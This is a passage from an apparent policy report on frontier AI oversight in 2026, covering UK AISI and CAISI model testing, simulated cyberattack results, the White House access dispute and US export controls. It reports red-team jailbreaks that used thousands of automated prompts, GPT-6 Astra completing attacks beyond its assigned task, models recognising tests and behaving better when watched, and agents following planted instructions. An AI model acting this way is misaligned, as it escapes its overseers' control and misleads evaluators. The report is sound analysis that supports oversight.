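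| A regulator behind the scheme | The NRC can close a plant | No dedicated regulator in the United States or Britain |

The small number of developers is the clearest point in favour of self-regulation. Six companies can agree on standards and notice when one falls behind much more easily than 1,500 chemical companies can. But this advantage lasts only while frontier models stay expensive to develop, and a group of American companies cannot discipline a Chinese developer that never joined.

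It is harder to judge whether the companies share enough of the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that an AI catastrophe would damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did. That seems plausible, since few voters could explain how one developer's safeguards differ from another's. The best counterargument comes from banking. Taylor and Wolak point out that the public could give up nuclear power because there were other ways to make electricity, whereas governments thought finance too essential to abandon. If governments come to see AI the same way, developers have less reason to fear that a rival's accident will shut them all down.

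Nuclear operators and AI developers also have different financial incentives. Nuclear operators under price regulation earned little extra by taking risks. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that they also effectively insured one another, because the Price-Anderson Act, the federal nuclear liability law, made them share the cost of an accident. AI developers can earn billions by launching first, and no comparable law makes Google pay for damage caused by OpenAI's models.

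Peer inspection would help with one problem in AI, which is that few people understand frontier models well and governments struggle to match their salaries. INPO dealt with the same problem by borrowing staff from utilities and paying its own experts industry wages. An engineer on loan from OpenAI could probably find faults at Anthropic that a civil servant would miss, but Anthropic would be showing its trade secrets to a competitor. Independent evaluators can avoid some of that conflict if they get similar access.

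The lack of a regulator is the most serious gap. The oil spill commission concluded that even strong industry self-policing can only supplement government oversight, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) similarly concluded that, for AI, self-regulation alone would "likely be insufficient". It also argued that voluntary schemes could build the infrastructure for formal regulation, which is the strongest reason to continue them now. Companies that already have auditors, test procedures and incident records will find it easier to comply with a law, and officials will know better what to put in it.

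### When each company waits for the others

Competition makes c depend on what other developers do. If Halden's q is exactly 0.25, it expects to lose $300 million by breaking its promise. A delay might cost Halden only $100 million if its main rival also delays, but $500 million if the rival launches and takes its customers. Halden would then delay if it expected the rival to delay, and launch otherwise. If the rival faces the same figures, both may delay or both may launch, even though both would prefer that they both delay.

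Game theorists call this an assurance game, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which Halden would launch even if it knew its rival would wait. Companies in an assurance game can cooperate without becoming more altruistic, but they need good reason to believe each other. Promises that outsiders can verify are therefore useful to competitors as well as to the public.

The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will wait. On these figures, Halden will wait only if it thinks the chance that nobody else will launch is more than 50%. Suppose it has five rivals, any of which could take its customers, and it thinks each has an independent 90% chance of waiting. The chance that all five wait is then 59%, which is enough for Halden to wait too. If Halden's confidence in each rival falls to 85%, the chance that all five wait drops to 44% and Halden launches.

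Anthropic's revised pause clause depends on what its competitors do. This gives the company an excuse not to pause whenever it can't tell what they are doing, and each competitor can use the same excuse.

The best evidence against this pessimistic view is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for its competitors to hold back. A model that exceeds its authorised scope can expose its owner to lawsuits and angry customers, so a delay may cost less than an executive worried about competitors assumes. Companies are most likely to show this kind of restraint when they would suffer from the failure, and less likely when the harm would fall on strangers or nobody could trace it to a particular model.

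Companies could agree to wait and to punish anyone who launched early, but antitrust law may limit how far they can go. King and Lenox mention that it often prevents trade associations from penalising members. A government can change companies' incentives directly by threatening legislation. If Halden thought that a visible breach had more than a 45% chance of bringing a costly law, it would hold back whatever its rival did. An American threat would restrain a Chinese rival much less.

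## Government testing institutes

A government that tests frontier models itself does not have to rely on the developer's account of what they can do. Britain has the best-funded institute for this work, and the United States has a much smaller one. Neither institute can compel a developer to provide a model. In September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to withhold their new models from the British institute, and for several weeks Britain's access was in doubt.

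### UK AISI and CAISI

Rishi Sunak's government founded UK AISI in November 2023. Earlier that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him that AI was developing at a pace that surprised even them. Companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", he said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave a more technical reason: some tests for national security risks require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. For example, to judge whether a chatbot's advice on making a weapon would work, a tester may need to know things that no government would tell a company.

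The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no statute of its own. It gives its budget as £66 million a year and says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

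Below the senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The Star reported that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Several leaders used to work in the industry. Jade Leung, the vice-chair, once led OpenAI's governance team, and Ian Hogarth, the chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The institute could hardly test frontier models without such people, but some of its staff may later want jobs at the companies they test.

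CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their major new models before and after release. It is now much weaker than its British counterpart. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). The government has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

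| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce |
| Budget | £66 million a year before the October increase | $10 million a year |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | An acting director who also runs CAISI's parent institute |
| Publication | Publishes some results and keeps many private | Had stopped publishing its model reports by August 2026 |
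| Power to demand a model | None | None |

The White House has also taken more control of CAISI. ABC News found that CAISI officials now report informally to a White House office. In October the administration planned to move three of them to the White House, under the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics worry that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Outsiders cannot tell which side is right while CAISI publishes nothing.

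### How UK AISI tests a model

The process starts with a voluntary agreement between UK AISI and a developer. The agreement sets up a working relationship, but the developer can still decide not to share a particular model.

The two sides then have to settle what kind of access the testers will get, because each kind answers a different question.

| What testers receive | What they can find out |
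|---|---|
| The model with its safeguards on | How hard it is for a user to get round the safeguards |
| The model with some or all safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got round them |
| Internal information, such as how the safeguards work | Why a safeguard failed, and where to look for other weaknesses |

Accounts differ on how much internal company information UK AISI gets. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The Star reported that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their safeguards and general methods but withhold the details of training. OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2025 that they had given government testers prototypes of their safeguards and versions of their models without some of the usual protections.

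Next, the testers choose or design tasks. UK AISI's early cybersecurity tests, in 2023, were mainly questions put to a chatbot. The institute moved on to "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text, and then to simulations of whole networks, according to its account in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The tasks have to keep getting harder because once every new model passes a test, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous.

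UK AISI's red team separately tests the safeguards. The Star's reporter watched four of its members try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a biological weapon. It refused at first, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then the newest version of ChatGPT.

The testers run each task several times because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They also must decide how much computing power to allow. For its simulated network attacks, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The Decoder reported that performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money might therefore have done better than the published result suggests.

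Finally, the institute sends its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, but it shares much of its work only with companies and certain government agencies. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers until the company fixed it. But the secrecy also means the public usually cannot check whether a company fixed the problems the testers found.

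### The simulated network attacks

UK AISI's best-known test is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

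In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the simulation The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that no model, including the earlier Mythos, had completed Cooling Tower before.

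Ten attempts are too few to show that the model's success rate doubled in a month. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (earlier Mythos, The Last Ones) | 30% | About 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 (newer Mythos, The Last Ones) | 60% | About 31% to 83% |
| 0 of 10 (hypothetical) | 0% | 0% to about 28% |

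The first two intervals overlap a great deal. Overlap alone does not prove that two results are compatible, but a direct comparison also shows no clear difference. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. UK AISI would need about 42 attempts by each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, which would be expensive at up to 100 million tokens an attempt. The result on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the newer version really was better, since the older one had never finished it.

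Ten attempts are much better at showing that a model can do something at all than at measuring how often it succeeds. If Mythos Preview had only a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it would have only about a 1% chance of finishing three or more times in ten. An attacker doesn't need a high success rate. Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval, someone who could make 20 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

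Showing that a model is safe is much harder than showing that it is dangerous. In a test of ten attempts, a model that succeeds at a dangerous task a quarter of the time would still fail all ten in about one of every 18 such tests. A regulator would therefore need far more attempts to clear a model for release than to issue a warning.

A simulation also differs from a real network, where a company under attack may notice and respond. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* warned that the three successes give only a partial picture because of the test environment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a related objection from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That is a fair warning against treating a test score as a forecast,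 though safeguards may be part of the reason no catastrophe followed.

### What UK AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI also tests whether models do harmful things that nobody asked for. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the institute had tested a version of GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assigned task, through software that those targets relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. All the runs took place in a simulation.

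The significance of the difference depends on the number of runs. With 48 runs of each model, those percentages would mean 14 and 3 attacks. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%, which do not overlap.

OpenAI's own tests had given almost the opposite impression, since GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to break into surrounding systems and Astra never did. The two sets of results may be compatible, because OpenAI counted attempts, whereas UK AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. The scenarios also differed. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra reliably stayed within its task, and UK AISI found that it did not always do so. This is a strong argument for testers who do not work for the developer.

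UK AISI reported the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have known about it earlier, but early customers could not take it into account when deciding whether to use the model. The figures are for Astra without its filters, so they do not show how often the released product would complete such an attack.

### Fixes without delays

There is good evidence that government testing has led companies to repair their safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, told The Star that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said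 the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because government testers had found a general method of getting round them.

These accounts come mostly from people with a reason to present the partnership as a success, but they describe specific faults and repairs, which is more than most of the companies' voluntary promises have produced.

Evidence that testing has delayed a release is much weaker. There is no well-known case of a developer publicly holding a model back because of UK AISI's findings. Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos Preview to the general public when the institute published its results, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own internal tests. Outsiders would not know if a company delayed a launch by a week to fix a fault that the institute had reported privately.

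The Star reported that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Companies released those models anyway, in many cases presumably after fixing some of the gaps. Testing has therefore made products slightly safer, but there is little sign so far that it has changed decisions about whether to launch them.

### Other institutes and their network

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore are among the countries that have formed similar institutes. Several of them joined Britain and the United States in an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members began with a trial test of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. In 2025 they tested safeguards in ten languages, with Singapore leading, and then tested AI agents for risks such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

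Those joint exercises mainly developed testing methods, and they have not given the smaller members the early access that Britain has. The Star reported that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. The network's more practical benefit is that members can use one another's tools. UK AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, for free, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes already use it. On 30 November Burnham offered other countries UK AISI's expertise as well, according to the Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

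Any institute can test open-weight models without asking the developer's permission. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents based on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. According to UK AISI, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

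This makes early testing of closed models more valuable. If a closed model can do something dangerous, governments may have only about half a year before anyone can download a model that does the same. The delay also means that an institute that loses early access to American models can still learn a good deal about what is coming, but only later.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Testers often have little time before a planned launch, while thousands of users can spend months afterwards looking for ways round the safeguards. Short tests are particularly bad at finding dangers that depend on long tasks or large amounts of computing, such as the attacks on which Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit. The institute also cannot be sure that customers will get the version it tested.

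Models can also recognise a test. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers that it thought they were testing it. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. UK AISI studies whether models notice tests and change their behaviour. More realistic scenarios help, but capable models are also likely to get better at spotting the remaining differences between tests and real use. A bad result is easier to believe than a good one, since a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test may well do so at other times.

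Developers can also distort the results by training a model on a test's questions or by choosing the tests on which it does best, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* points out. UK AISI can guard against this by writing its own tasks and keeping them secret. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that even then, testing a model is not enough to show that products built on it are safe in real conditions. A hospital that connects a model to its patient records creates risks that no test of the model alone could cover.

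Even when a test finds a danger, neither UK AISI nor ministers can stop the release. The institute's influence depends on companies wanting its advice, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them. If it publishes a critical report, the company might not let it test the next model.

### The White House's request

UK AISI began to lose access on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic had made the model available only to some American organisations. In its announcement, quoted in enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible.

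De Zoete, one of UK AISI's directors, played down the loss in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. British officials were less relaxed in private, speaking of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by ITPro.

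On 24 September Politico reported that the White House was at least partly responsible for the problem. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

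The American reasoning has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous to everyone who has not yet fixed them, and every additional group with access adds some risk of a leak. But the official's claim about a long-standing policy is hard to reconcile with what happened in April, when UK AISI received Mythos Preview early enough to publish results within a week of its announcement. The claim would make sense only if American testers had already finished with the model by then. Letting American testers go first could also leave British testers with no early access. If a US review lasted for all of the 30 days that the June 2026 order allows, and the company then launched at once, British testers would get the model no earlier than the public.

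The request had no legal force over the companies, as far as anyone has disclosed. They had to choose between letting down UK AISI and annoying the White House, which could do them much more harm. Earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, which gave companies good reason to treat the request as something close to an order.

The dispute also came at a bad time for Burnham, who was in New York that week to promote UK AISI at the United Nations as a leader in AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

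On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without getting into trouble with the White House. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives.

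The next day Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he did not list them all. It is therefore unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never publicly admitted that the institute had lost access more widely.

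Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from Politico's report to the reversal. The interruption lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. During that time Britain mainly lost the chance to test models before launch and with their safeguards off. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, for example, both came out on 22 September, and testers could then have examined the released versions like any other customer. Mythos 5.1 was a more serious loss because British organisations could not get it at all, even though British networks might one day have to withstand a model like it.

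The reversal allows American companies to cooperate with UK AISI but doesn't oblige them to. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

### The case for a statutory footing

A British law could protect UK AISI as an organisation, or it could oblige companies to give the institute their models. Debates about a "statutory footing" often treat these as one idea, although the arguments for them are quite different.

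The case for protecting the organisation is strong, and the best evidence is what happened to CAISI. Within a year, it lost two directors, stopped publishing and came under closer White House control, without any change in the law. A British government could do much the same to UK AISI, which is only part of a ministry. A statute could give UK AISI's directors fixed terms and require it to publish its main findings once companies have had time to fix any faults. Such a statute would impose no duty on American companies, so they and the White House would have little reason to object.

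UK AISI describes itself as a start-up inside government, and a statute that set out its work in detail could stop it from turning quickly to new risks. Parliament could avoid most of this problem by guaranteeing the institute's independence in law without specifying its research programme.

A duty on companies to provide access is more contentious. The short British bill that ministers dropped in 2025 would have created one. Such a duty would make testing broader and more durable, and it would let UK AISI publish an unwelcome result without worrying about losing access to the next model. It would also give companies an answer to pressure from Washington. If Halden, the invented American developer, received a request like the one in September, it could reply that it had to submit its model to sell it in Britain.

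A duty tied to the British market would work only for a model that Halden wanted to sell there. It would have covered Claude Opus 5.5 but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. It also would not help much if the US government turned its request into a legal order, because an American company would almost certainly obey its own government, even if that meant leaving the British market. Only an agreement with Washington could deal with that problem.

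The main argument against a duty is that companies now give UK AISI more than a law could easily extract. Parliament can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to make the company's engineers explain candidly where they think the safeguards are weak. If the institute became an enforcer, companies might send lawyers to meetings and provide only what the law requires. That risk is a good reason to leave decisions about penalties to a separate regulator. But the objection has been weaker since September, when the companies' cooperation turned out to depend on the White House's permission.

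Ministers have not chosen either kind of law. In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making UK AISI less dependent on early access by having it set requirements for British firms that evaluate AI used in critical infrastructure, and lead research on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Both would be useful whatever the US government decided, although the first would need a wider mandate from ministers. The government would still need early access to learn what an unreleased model can do. A modest duty to submit models before they go on sale in Britain, alongside the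 voluntary agreements, would better protect UK AISI if a company changed its mind.

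## The US executive's use of existing powers

In June, ten days after Trump signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary, the Department of Commerce used export controls in a way that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all users worldwide. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from UK AISI, both companies already knew what the US government could do without a new statute.

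### What the June 2026 order asks for

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The full text, in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computer networks. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

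The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA's director and White House advisers. Developers cannot determine on their own whether a model qualifies, so the framework lets them ask the government while the model is under development. Because the definition considers only cyber capabilities, it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

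Developers of covered models can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations that the government helps to choose and that get the model early, for example to protect critical infrastructure. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. Halden, the invented American developer, could give officials a model on 1 March, offer it to partners on 31 March and still not be selling it to the public in May.

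An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the final text as otherwise nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that a still earlier draft would have made the review mandatory. Thirty days is enough to repeat the kind of cyber tests that UK AISI runs, but it leaves little time to fix any problems found before the partners receive the model.

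The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3, though many readers took it as a promise that the government would not license AI. Another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, including export licensing. A third states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so if officials kept a model for 50 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order.

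### The framework nobody outside can read

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been finished on time, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies.

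The order does not require this secrecy, since it classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) quotes an official who accepted that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It wanted the procedure, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but did not ask for the benchmark.

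CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy and the administration reached an agreement in the lawsuit that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The White House does not appear to have released the text since.

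Outsiders therefore know little about the framework beyond what Trump's order told the agencies to put in it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as a review of certain models whose developers do not release their code to the public. If that means open-weight models are exempt, the framework leaves out the models that are hardest to withdraw after a mistake.

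### Eighteen days in June

Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Protect Democracy says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

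Press reports said the letter was prompted by an American company, which had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and reach the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique to consist of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any special technique.

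Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down a fault in its own product. But if it was right about GPT-5.5, the government had shut down one company's models over something customers could still buy from a competitor. Anthropic also pointed out that it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and others to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of these testers had found a general way round them.

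An American official confirmed on 13 June that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter three days later. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued, asking a federal court to cancel the directive.

Commerce partly relented in a second letter on 26 June, allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model with hundreds of millions of users, stayed offline.

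OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day, but only for a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company had limited the launch at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from network defenders, among others. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) went further, reporting that the government had approved each of about 20 partners by name.

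Commerce lifted all the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. OpenAI began releasing Sol to the public on 9 July.

| | The June 2026 order | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Invitation | Licence requirement | Request |
| When the government stepped in | Before release | After release | Just before release |
| Who had early or continued access | Partners chosen with the government | From 26 June, selected US organisations, for Mythos 5 only | About 20 partners |
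| How long the limits lasted | Up to 30 days for government access, then no stated limit | 18 days | 13 days |

The new framework did not yet exist, so neither company was following it. OpenAI described its limited launch as a temporary step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Such requests had begun before the order. In the spring, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations.

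By July the press was reporting that the White House chose who got access to new models. The White House denied that it approves releases, and the order rules out preclearance, but Quartz (2026) reported that Sol went on general release after the administration "approved a broad release". Both accounts can be true in a narrow sense, because no law required OpenAI to wait for permission, but it held the model back when officials asked and released it once they had no objection. The effect on customers was much the same as that of a licensing requirement.

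### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which lets its export control bureau privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second is a separate regulation that lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

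The second ground fits the letter poorly, because Commerce restricted all foreigners, not just those linked to the listed countries. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with these hacking abilities could plausibly interest foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that basis unprecedented.

Using a model may not even be an export. Someone in Toronto who sends Fable a question gets text back, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised that remote access to software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it.

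The same difficulty applies to foreigners living in the United States. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of the model involves no such release, because users never see its weights, architecture or code. That argument doesn't cover employees who work directly with the weights.

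The government's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese companies copy its models' abilities this way. On this argument, access that lets a competitor extract the technology amounts to releasing it. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The rules do not count giving a foreigner object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to source code. The comparison is persuasive, but it would be somewhat weaker if distillation turned out to be much easier than reverse engineering.

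Other powers that the government might have used have problems of their own.

| Power | Attraction | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Private letter to one company, as in June | Takes effect within hours | Access may not be an export |
| Published entry on the export control list | Every developer would face the same rule | Officials would have to define which models are dangerous, and the government abandoned Biden-era controls on model weights in 2025 |
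| Emergency sanctions powers | Already restrict some cloud services for Russia | Congress exempted "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |

A published entry would be the fairest of these, because companies would know in advance what triggers a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that once the bureau has settled on technical limits, it could use a temporary category for items it has not yet classified.

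The legal doubts did not help Anthropic much. It complied the same evening. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, so the court may never decide whether they were lawful. The government can therefore try the same legal theory again. A company that wants to challenge it in court would have to keep its model offline during the case, or break the order and risk the penalties.

### How compulsion changes a request

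An export control letter can arrive the same afternoon, while a threat of legislation is slow and uncertain. Suppose, using invented figures, that Halden's newest model would earn $50 million a day and the White House asks for a delay that would cost $300 million. A directive like the one in June, which lasted 18 days, would cost Halden $900 million. Halden should therefore accept the delay if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a directive by more than about 33 percentage points.

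This threat secures cooperation far more effectively than anything in the voluntary pledges. Whether it makes models safer depends on what triggers it. A company has a reason to behave well only if doing so protects it, and Anthropic lost its models after giving American officials a chance to test the safeguards. Other developers could reasonably conclude that careful testing matters less than staying on good terms with the administration.

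### SI Force and the missing penalty

Trump set up SI Force on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its main job is to recommend policy within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. Trump has also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on the risks, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish-language version of an AP story.

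On 9 October SI Force, a White House task force, stated that incident reporting was "not optional", but it named no penalty for companies that fail to report. A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, so it would need to use another agency's powers or persuade Congress to pass a law. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require reports on safety tests of the most powerful models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

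A week after SI Force's statement, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA took a less strict approach, publishing ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. One is to notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but all ten are voluntary. A company's lawyer who read both documents would probably advise that reporting is wise but not required.

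The practices do include a definition of an incident, which SI Force will need if it wants a real duty. Their term is "SI control incident", SI being the administration's preferred name for AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it means an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. The agencies also define a near miss, an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near misses are worth reporting because they reveal weak controls before anyone gets hurt.

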